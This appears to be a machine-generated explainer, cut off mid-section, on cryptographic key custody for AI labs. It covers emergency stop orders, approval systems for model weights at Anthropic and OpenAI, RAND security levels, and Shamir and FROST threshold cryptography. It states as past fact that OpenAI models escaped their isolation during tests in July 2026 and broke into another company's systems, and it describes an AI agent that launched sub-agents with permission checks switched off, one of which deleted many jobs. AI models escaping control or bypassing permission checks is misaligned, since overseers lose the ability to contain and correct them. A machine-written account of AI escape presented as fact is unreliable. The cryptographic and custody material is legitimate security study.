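# Cryptographic key custody for emergency shutdown and model weight access in AI labs

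## What the keys control and the two ways custody can fail

Cryptographic key custody concerns who holds the secret numbers (keys) that decrypt files and authorize commands, and on what terms they may use them. Banks and the operators of the internet's naming system have practised it for years. It matters to AI labs because keys could control who can shut down a capable model and who can decrypt its weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

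A lab must be able to stop a model even if some of the people whose approval it needs refuse, disappear or believe a false story. But nobody should be able to stop the model or take the weights alone, whether they are the chief executive or an intruder using an engineer's account. Dividing keys among several people helps with the second requirement but makes the first harder to meet, because every extra approver is one more person who may be unavailable. After OpenAI models escaped their isolation during tests in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

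### The weights and their many copies

The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic. To run a model, a computer combines these numbers with the user's input in a long series of multiplications, in an order set by the model's architecture. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model without further contact with the lab. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible consequences of someone stealing or altering the weights.

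A lab keeps many copies of a model's weights. It stores the weight files and their backups, along with checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training that researchers may want to go back to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, lists four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model to answer requests), fine-tuning, and research into the model's internal workings. Inference alone can put copies on many machines at once.

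Some of those machines belong to other companies. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* notes that Anthropic's Claude models are available on all three major cloud platforms, and Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models became available from Amazon's cloud in April 2026. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, each model provider's models run in a dedicated deployment account that the provider cannot access, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The company that trained a model may therefore have no direct control over some of the copies serving its customers, and presumably has to go through the cloud company to stop them.

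*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring a model's use requires covering every running instance, and suggests keeping the weights in a small number of physical locations for that reason. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, since an order must reach every copy to stop the model.

### What a key does

Keys do two jobs. The first is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest kind, the same key encrypts and decrypts the file. Storage systems commonly encrypt the file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key held in a guarded service. The custodians then have only one small key to guard, however large the file is. The customer-controlled keys described in Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* work this way.

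The second job is signing messages. A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not hide the contents. It uses a pair of keys: the private key makes the signature, and the public key checks it. Knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. A lab could therefore put the public key on every machine in a cluster, and each machine could check a stop order (an authenticated command to halt the model) without holding the private key needed to sign one.

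A t-of-n rule spreads either job over a group of n key holders, so that any t of them can act together but fewer cannot. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three holders can act but two cannot. Software can enforce the rule by counting approvals, or cryptography can enforce it by making the operation impossible without enough shares of the key. Thiergart and colleagues accept both methods for the two-person approval they want on sensitive operations involving protected weights and the keys to them. Cryptographic enforcement is stronger because an administrator of the approval software may be able to change how it counts, but can't change how many shares the cryptography requires.

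Even sound cryptography protects only part of the control path, which is everything between a human decision and its effect, including the screen on which an approver reads the request, the approval software, the network, the credentials and the machines that carry out the decision. Cloud services have what Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a control plane, a set of administration interfaces through which an operator can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policy. An administrator with full access to these interfaces can stop a model without holding a share of any key.

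### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files in storage, and encryption in transit protects files moving between machines. Both are routine. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists both for unreleased weights, along with multi-party approval and detailed logging.

Encryption in use, which would protect the weights while the model runs, is the hard part because the model's multiplications ordinarily need the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so the machine has to decrypt the weights fully. Engineers can instead keep the decrypted weights in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. This environment can also produce an attestation,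 a signed statement of what software it is running.

Hardware protection is still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplications, because data there is unencrypted during computation. They also note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for memory isolation, and that the makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Hardware protection for weights and other components at runtime ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

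### Reading, running, stopping, restarting

People who talk about "controlling a model" often conflate four powers that are useful to separate. Reading the weights means getting them in a copyable form. Running them means having a machine load and use them. Stopping means halting the running copies, and restarting means lifting a stop.

People can run a model without being able to read its weights, although the machine itself must read them. A key service can be set up to release the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment that has attested to running approved software, and never to a person. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* has the model's provider set the policy for releasing the key, while the platform operator manages the physical machines, launches and incident response without being trusted with unencrypted weights or keys. The operator can therefore shut down a model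 whose weights it cannot read. Allowing people to read the weights gives them access to a usable decryption key or the decrypted file, so this permission deserves separate and stricter custody.

A stop order needs a signature key but not a decryption key, because the machines only have to verify that the order is genuine. Restart orders should be signed with a different key. If one key signed both, anyone who could stop a model could also cancel a stop, and a thief who obtained the key could cancel every stop. Separate keys also let a lab require fewer approvals to stop than to restart. A restart usually needs the decryption key too, since the machines have to load the weights again.

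In its December 2025 draft of *Recommendation for Key Management*, NIST, the US standards agency, advises that a key should generally serve only one purpose. Using one key for two processes can weaken either of them, and a narrow use limits the damage if the key leaks. Different uses can also require a key to last for different lengths of time. NIST suggests that a private signature key last about one to three years at most, after which its owner should destroy it, but a decryption key has to last as long as anyone needs to open the files it protects. A lab that used one key both to sign stop orders and to decrypt its archive of old models would have to either keep the key longer than NIST suggests or destroy it while people still needed the archive.

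OpenAI's handling of the prototype from the July incident shows that the powers are separate in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Deactivating a model leaves its file in place, and anyone who could open it before still can. Encrypting the file doesn't affect a copy that is already running.

### Why withholding a key does not stop a running model

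Encrypting a model's weights and dividing the key among trustworthy people does not let them stop the model by withholding the key, although the points above suggest that it would.

Ordinary encrypted disks show why. When a customer attaches such a disk to a virtual machine, the cloud service uses the master key once, to decrypt the disk's data key, and keeps the data key in the hardware that handles reading and writing. If the customer then makes the master key unusable, this has "no immediate effect" on the machine or the disk, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, because the hardware is using the data key. The hardware keeps that key until someone detaches the disk, and the next attempt to attach it fails. In a 2026 post on its security blog, AWS warns that a disk can run for months or years without a call to the key service and still need the master key for its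 next restart.

Google Cloud offers a partial remedy by letting a customer set a virtual machine to shut down when someone revokes the key to one of its disks. Google Cloud states that the machine then shuts down within seven hours, which is a long time in an emergency. The customer must also choose this setting beforehand, because the default, according to Google Cloud's interface reference, is to take no action.

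When a model is answering requests, its server has already read the weights from disk into accelerator memory, so even cutting off the disk would not by itself remove them. The people withholding the key can only block later loads, such as when a lab adds a server, restarts a machine after a crash, or moves the model to another data center. The number of running copies would presumably shrink as machines failed and could not reload, but not on a schedule anyone had chosen. To halt the copies in memory, the lab needs a stop order that reaches the machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes the related point that no single red button exists, because strong AI systems run across many computers.

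Withholding the key does not stop a thief from using a stolen unencrypted copy of the weights, because the copy works without the key. The same is true of a forgotten backup that someone saved without encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights.

Destroying the key, like withholding it, blocks new loads but does not stop a copy of the model that is already running. Destruction is worse because it also makes the encrypted files permanently unreadable, including any that investigators might need. Disabling the key blocks new loads too, and the lab can reverse it.

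### Blocking and abuse

Custody can fail through blocking, when people cannot carry out a legitimate action, or through abuse, when someone can carry out an illegitimate one. An action is legitimate if the people entitled to decide on it approved it and accurately understood what they were approving. A legitimate decision may still be unwise, since no arrangement of keys can guarantee good judgment. Each of the four powers can be tested for both failures.

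| Power | Blocking | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Investigators cannot open a checkpoint they need | An insider copies the file and leaves with it |
| Running them | The lab cannot load an approved model onto new servers | Someone runs a private copy without monitoring |
| Stopping | A dangerous model keeps running while approvers argue or sleep | One person shuts down a service that many others depend on |
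| Restarting | The lab has fixed the fault but cannot gather enough approvals | Someone revives the model before anyone knows what went wrong |

The eight failures differ in severity. A lab loses money and trust from a wrongful stop but can usually undo it within hours or days, whereas it cannot recall a leaked file. Failing to stop a dangerous model may also be irreversible, and OpenAI's framework counts the inability to shut a model down reliably as a form of "loss of control", one of its four categories of severe risk.

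Measures against abuse tend to increase blocking. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues repeats NIST's caution that organizations should consider the risks of two-person approval where safety requires an immediate response. A guard against accidents can also obstruct a deliberate act. AWS offers customers a rule that prevents anyone from disabling or deleting a key used within, for example, the past 365 days. This is sensible protection against a careless administrator, but a lab that applied it to the master key for its weights would have to lift the rule before revoking the key in an emergency.

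Outsiders know little about how AI labs handle these choices. OpenAI's framework mentions multi-party approval without giving the number of approvers, doesn't name anyone who may order a stop, and omits encryption of data in use from a list of measures that the company calls non-exhaustive. The SL5 standard is a first draft of what labs ought to do, and the cloud manuals describe disks and virtual machines in general. Labs have a fair reason to withhold details of custody, since these help attackers, but outsiders can't check much as a result. There is more evidence from internet infrastructure, elections and finance, where custodians have publicly lost keys, failed to appear or signed the wrong thing. Those cases are good evidence about how people handle keys, but weaker evidence about stopping a process already running on many machines, some of them in other companies' buildings.

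## How AI labs now approve access to model weights

At Anthropic and OpenAI, an employee who wants access to a model's weights must file a request in an internal system, and someone else must approve it before the system grants access. Each company has published only a few paragraphs about this process, but they are enough to trace the stages of a request, and they suggest that access depends on software counting the approvals rather than on cryptography.

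### A request at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's ASL-3 safeguards, gives the clearest account of how an AI lab approves access to model weights. Anthropic adopted these safeguards in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 also covers the security of the weights, because filters on a model's inputs and outputs cannot stop a thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere.

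Anthropic calls its approval system two-party control. An employee who wants access to the weights first proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that signs a one-time challenge from the system they are logging in to, and then gives a justification. A second person must authorize the access at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic expects this to make it harder for someone who takes over a single employee's account to reach the weights, and to give the security team less to monitor.

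An expiry date on access matters as much as a second approval, because an employee with permanent access never has to file a request. In an October 2024 plan on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would use multi-party authorization to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access limited to the fewest permissions necessary.

Other controls limit what a thief could do with a stolen login. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists ten weight security controls, including the second approval. Employees can reach systems containing weights only from devices that the company manages and has explicitly approved. Those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, and anyone using a privileged cloud account has to log in again every hour.

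Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which take up several terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of ten megabytes a second, copying out two terabytes would take more than two days, giving monitors time to notice. The limit would slow a theft even if the requester and the approver were working together, as long as neither could lift it. In 2025 Anthropic described its limit as preliminary and experimental.

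Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 lists the same kinds of control, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In the February report, it had attached a redacted note to the second-approval control, so outsiders don't know what qualifications apply to that control.

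### AccessManager and OpenAI's newer framework

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described AccessManager, an internal service that handled requests for access to many kinds of resource. AccessManager sent each request to the people who could approve it under that resource's policy. OpenAI could make these policies "stringent or flexible". The policy for storage that held model weights required approval from more than one party. Permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed.

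The service also used GPT-4 to suggest roles. When an employee searched for a resource, the model proposed a specific role that gave access to it, so that fewer people would end up with broad permissions. The employee could catch a bad suggestion when making the request, and an approver could catch it later if the policy required approval.

That account is more than two years old, and OpenAI may have changed the system since. At the time, the company ran its research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud and relied partly on Microsoft's software to control access to the weights. Microsoft's identity service handled logins, and Azure checked each attempt to reach the stored weights.

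The May 2026 framework is newer but gives less detail about procedure. Besides the encryption, logging and multi-party approval already mentioned, OpenAI lists multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It also inspects the sites that host the weights, screens employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual internal activity. The list does not include AccessManager or expiring permissions, though OpenAI does not present it as complete. A separate entry covers interfaces staff can use to access model parameters. OpenAI restricts these to authorized personnel, limits the rate of access and regularly reviews permissions, but says only that access, when granted, "may be monitored and logged."

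California requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply, and Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 that also covers how it protects model weights.

### Who could override an approval

If a t-of-n rule were enforced cryptographically, even an administrator of the approval system could not bypass it, but neither company's description suggests this kind of enforcement. AccessManager granted permissions according to a policy, and Anthropic describes two-party control as a system that "automates the requirement" for a second authorization. In an ordinary design of this kind, the storage service decrypts the file for any account that has permission. The approvers hold no part of the key, so an administrator who can grant permission directly can give an account access without them.

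Several of the controls use cryptography, but mostly to verify identity. The table is based on how such controls usually work, since neither company has published its implementation.

| Control | What enforces it | Who might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Security key at login | Cryptography, which proves that the person has the device | An administrator who can register a new device for the account |
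| Justification | The approver's judgment | An approver who does not read it |
| Second approval | Software that counts approvals | An administrator who can edit the policy or grant access directly |
| Automatic expiry | Software, or credentials with an end date | An administrator who can issue new ones |
| Encryption at rest | Cryptography | Anyone whose account the key service accepts |
| Limit on outgoing data | Network software and equipment | An administrator who can raise the limit |

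Both labs have also tried to restrain the administrators. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes and, on every change, a digital signature showing who submitted it. OpenAI required multiple parties to approve code before it reached the branch used for deployment. Its automated tools also enforced the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day, so a setting that an administrator had quietly loosened by hand might soon have been restored. These measures make it much harder for an administrator to act alone, but they depend on other software that also has administrators.

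Both companies acknowledge exceptions. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was sometimes "vital" to allow them for research, with other controls to compensate. Anthropic's 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work. Exceptions are probably normal for fast-growing companies with many systems, but neither company has published how many it has or whether any concern weights.

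A software check at Anthropic lapsed without anyone deciding to remove it. According to rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. It has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the bypass. The account does not involve anyone taking weights, but approval software for weights could fail in the same way. If access instead required combining enough shares of a cryptographic key, an outdated instruction could not remove that requirement.

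Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions threshold cryptography or identifies who holds the decryption keys, though a lab may use threshold cryptography for its weights without saying so. Both documents also omit who can act as the second approver, how long a permission lasts, and how often approvers refuse requests. These facts would help an outsider judge the approvals. A dishonest employee can pick a friend if any colleague qualifies as the second approver, but requests may get stuck at night or during a crisis if only a few managers do. The refusal rate matters because an approver who has never refused a request may not be reading them.

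### RAND's five security levels

Labs and their critics often measure weight security on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop. Anthropic's policy cites the report as guidance.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
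| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-effort attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state institutions, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same institutions, in their highest-priority operations |

RAND based level 3 on an attack by something like ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and level 5 on an attack by a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion.

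RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and authorizing fewer people to access them. It also recommended insider-threat programs and confidential computing, which protects the weights in trusted execution environments while the model runs. For level 5, RAND envisioned special hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much as an HSM uses a key without releasing it.

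Later documents build on the scale. The draft *SL5 Standard* is named after the top level and sets specific requirements for it, including the two-person approval described earlier. A sample framework from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sets a minimum of level 3, with encryption of unreleased weights, measures against insider threats and limits on unmonitored internal access.

For models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. The commentary supports the higher standard but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone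 outside.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, and treats the security of model weights as one of the common components. Such policies and levels are hard to compare with Anthropic's two-party control because a target for which attackers to stop doesn't specify how many people must approve a request. Labs could meet the same target with quite different custody arrangements.

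RAND's level 3 covers threats from insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with it, does not cover threats from the insiders with the most access.

### Insiders outside Anthropic's standard

On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

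Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Employees who can use two-party control to get at the weights are therefore sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 is robust against them. The need for a second approval may well stop some of them, but Anthropic's formal commitment covers only outsiders and basic insiders.

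Anthropic explained the exclusion in its February 2026 report by saying that defending against sophisticated insiders and the more capable state attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. In August, according to rud.is, it added that no frontier AI developer currently met that bar. That seems a fair account of the difficulty, and stating the limit openly is better than promising protection that does not exist. But when Anthropic calls its weights "highly protected", it means something narrower than a casual reader would assume.

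### The dispute over cloud-provider staff

The definition left open whether the staff of Anthropic's data center partners are attackers whom ASL-3 must withstand or are excluded as insiders. Claude runs in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where staff work close to machines that process its weights. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access to model deployments.

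In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. In the policy, Anthropic promised protection against "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at the companies hosting the weights. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He pointed out that Anthropic's own white paper with Pattern Labs recommends protections for this situation, most of which were not yet standard in data centers.

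Habryka thought a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He did not call Anthropic's use of their data centers reckless, but objected that a company should honor its written commitments.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that he thought the May 2025 amendment had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

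Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the broader reading would increase the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to two or three thousand. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to weights. He had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone authorized to access the weights themselves, and even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to systems that process weights.

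This clarification shifted the dispute from what had seemed a question of definition to whether someone with physical access to the machines can get the weights out. Karnofsky now counted partner employees who had physical access to the machines, but no authorized access to the weights, among the attackers ASL-3 covered. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners. Habryka thought such protection was unlikely.

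Another participant in the thread defended the cloud companies with the example of Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that isolates customers' workloads on its servers. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, can access customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim, so physical access to a server should not by itself give access to the data on it. Habryka accepted that nobody could simply walk up to a server, but answered that people with unlimited access to hardware had a long history of successful attacks.

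Each side is right about a different attacker. Controls such as Nitro's are good evidence that a lone technician or a curious manager could not read the weights through the normal administrative tools. The evidence favors Habryka in the scenario he describes, where a team has executive backing and time to work on the hardware itself, because the makers of confidential-computing hardware exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Releasing the decryption key only to attested machines would make such an attack harder, but it depends on the same hardware. Anthropic's strongest points are that a theft would be a serious crime and, if discovered, a commercial disaster for the cloud company. These are reasons to expect that nobody will try, but they don't show that an attempt could be stopped.

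Another objection in the thread applies regardless of cloud companies. One commenter wrote that if the exclusion covers a large share of technical employees, it is hard to see how Anthropic can be highly protected against organized cybercrime, since criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. Two-party control partly answers this, because a criminal with one employee's account would still need somebody to approve the request. It would not help if the account had persistent access. In 2024 Anthropic planned to remove high-privilege persistent access, but its definition still provides for insiders who have persistent access.

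Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Three months later, Anthropic's February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders as those with access, or the ability to request access, to "systems that process model weights". It still listed corporate espionage among the threats the company meant to withstand.

### Plans to reduce direct access

Labs could rely less on approvals if fewer people needed direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering several ambitious security projects. One was a pilot in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would go through an API, so that nobody would handle the raw weights. Another was a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's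 whole life cycle, starting with research. A third was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles.

By April Anthropic had picked two other projects from its options. The first was a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks. The second was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which guards against someone secretly altering the model. Anthropic may be pursuing the rejected ideas in another program, but it has not made them public goals of this one.

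In the October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototypes for both. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future, although its prototype had mostly tested how much isolation reduced productivity and did not focus on physical security. The company also added goals for the physical security of data centers, as it builds more of its own. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

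The interface-only pilot would have changed custody the most. Researchers who can only send requests to a model never receive a copy they could steal, so no approver has to decide whether to trust them with one. The interface would need to do more than ordinary chat, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and studying its internal workings requires seeing the intermediate values it computes. It would also need to keep users from gradually reconstructing the weights through that access.

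## Splitting a key among several people

A lab that wanted cryptography, rather than approval software, to enforce a t-of-n rule would probably start with secret sharing, which splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. The standard method dates from 1979 and uses little more than school algebra. Its main weakness is that someone has to reassemble the key to use it. Threshold signatures and threshold decryption avoid this, but they are more complicated and restrict the lab to particular algorithms, some of which AI companies are now hurrying to replace.

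### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for each possible group of five, and nobody in that group can have its key. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

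Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret can be the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, because someone with only t − 1 points can't rule out any height.

To share a secret s among n holders, a dealer picks random numbers a₁ to aₜ₋₁ and forms the polynomial

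f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than both s and n, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Nobody receives f(0), because that is the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 17 and the rule is 2-of-3. The dealer picks one random number, 5, so f(x) = 7 + 5x. For holders 1, 2 and 3, f(x) is 12, 17 and 22. Dividing by 17 leaves remainders of 12, 0 and 5, so the shares are the points (1, 12), (2, 0) and (3, 5).

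Any two holders can recover the 7 by multiplying each share by a number called a Lagrange weight and adding the results. The weight for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over every other holder j who takes part. If holders 1 and 3 take part, the weights are

λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2

Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. So λ₁ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 10, and λ₃ is −9, which is the same as 8 modulo 17. The holders then compute 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160. Since 160 is 9 × 17 + 7, the remainder is 7. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so they do not need to be secret.

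Holder 1 knows only that f(1) = 12. If the secret were 0, the dealer's random number must have been 12. If the secret were 1, it must have been 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one random number in this way, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any of them, so holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret. More computing power would not help. Cutting a key into pieces is much less secure, because someone who has half the digits has far fewer left to guess. Real schemes replace 17 with a number about 77 digits long, but the argument is the same.

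Each share is as long as the secret, so a lab would split the short master key rather than the terabytes of weights it protects. The dealer can also give one person several shares. In Shamir's example, signing a company's checks requires three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can therefore sign alone, and a lab would be trying to remove that power.

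### The moment when the key is whole

In Shamir's example, each executive carries a share of the company's signature key on a magnetic card. A signing device reads any three cards, generates "a temporary copy" of the key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Shamir pointed out that the device contains no secret information, so it needs no protection against inspection.

That is true only between signatures. During a signature, one machine holds the whole key, and someone who tampered with the machine beforehand could keep a copy. They could then sign alone for as long as anyone accepts the key. The shares would still work, so the holders would have no sign that someone had copied the key.

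The key also exists whole at the start if a dealer creates it. The holders must then trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares, according to *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024).

This matters more when people use the key often. If investigators need to open one archived checkpoint, the lab can rebuild the key on an isolated machine and afterwards encrypt the file again under a new key. But the lab would want to rehearse stop orders, and every rehearsal would expose the key it needs in a real emergency.

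### Creating a key that nobody has seen

A threshold signature is a single digital signature that t holders make jointly without ever assembling the key. To get the full benefit, they also have to create the key without a dealer, through distributed key generation. Each holder acts as the dealer for a small secret of their own, sends a share of it to each of the others, and then adds up the shares they received. Adding straight lines gives another straight line, so the totals are shares of the sum of all the small secrets, which is the key.

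The shares from the earlier example could have come about this way (all numbers are modulo 17):

| | Line chosen | Sent to holder 1 | Sent to holder 2 | Sent to holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + 3x | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| Holder 3 | 13 + x | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 7 + 5x | 12 | 0 | 5 |

Each holder knows one line and one column of shares. Nobody has seen the 7.

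A dishonest holder could try to spoil this by sending shares that do not lie on one line, or by waiting for the others' contributions and then choosing their own to steer the total. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) uses a setup of this kind. To guard against both attacks, it requires holders to check that the shares they receive are consistent and to commit to their random numbers before anyone reveals anything. It also requires at least one contributor to be honest.

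### Signing with FROST

FROST is a widely studied threshold version of the Schnorr signature. Connolly and colleagues wrote its specification, RFC 9591, for a research group associated with the internet's main standards body, but the specification is not a standard.

Schnorr signatures use a group, a set of elements that can be added together, with a fixed element G. The private key is a secret number s, and the public key is PK = s·G. Computing PK from s is easy, but finding s from PK, called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible for ordinary computers if the group is large enough.

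A single signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, and computes

R = r·G

c = H(R, PK, m)

z = r + c·s

where m is the message and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. The signature consists of R and z. To verify it, a machine recomputes c and checks that z·G = R + c·PK. The two sides match because z·G = (r + c·s)·G.

The last step of signing only adds secret numbers and multiplies by the public number c, so each holder can do part of it with their own share. In FROST, they do this in two rounds, usually with a coordinator who passes messages between them.

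In round one, each participating holder i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ·G and Eᵢ = eᵢ·G.

In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder computes

ρᵢ = H₁(PK, m, all commitments, i)

R = the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all participants

c = H₂(R, PK, m)

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

Here H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is the Lagrange weight from before. The coordinator adds the zᵢ to get z, and the signature is again R and z. The number ρᵢ ties a holder's contribution to this message and this set of commitments, which guards against forgeries that were possible in earlier threshold versions of Schnorr.

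The example with shares 12 and 5 shows that the holders' results add up to what a single signer would get. Suppose holders 1 and 3 take part, their combined nonces dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ are 6 and 2, and c is 3. Holder 1 computes 6 + 10 × 12 × 3 = 366, which is 9 modulo 17. Holder 3 computes 2 + 8 × 5 × 3 = 122, which is 3 modulo 17. The total is 12. A single signer with the whole key, 7, and the nonce 6 + 2 = 8 would compute 8 + 3 × 7 = 29, which is also 12 modulo 17.

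A machine checks a group's signature the same way it checks a single signer's. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that standard verifiers for Ed25519 and Ed448, two common signature schemes, already accept. A lab could therefore move from one key holder to a group without changing the software that checks stop orders.

The same public arithmetic can also be used to detect bad shares. In Shamir's original scheme, if holder 3 submitted 6 by mistake, the two holders would get 15 instead of 7, and the calculation would not show whose share was wrong. With a group, a dealer can publish 7·G and 5·G without revealing the numbers, and holder 3 can check that their share times G, which is 5·G, equals 7·G + 3·(5·G). In FROST, the coordinator can similarly check each holder's contribution to a signature.

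### What FROST demands of its holders

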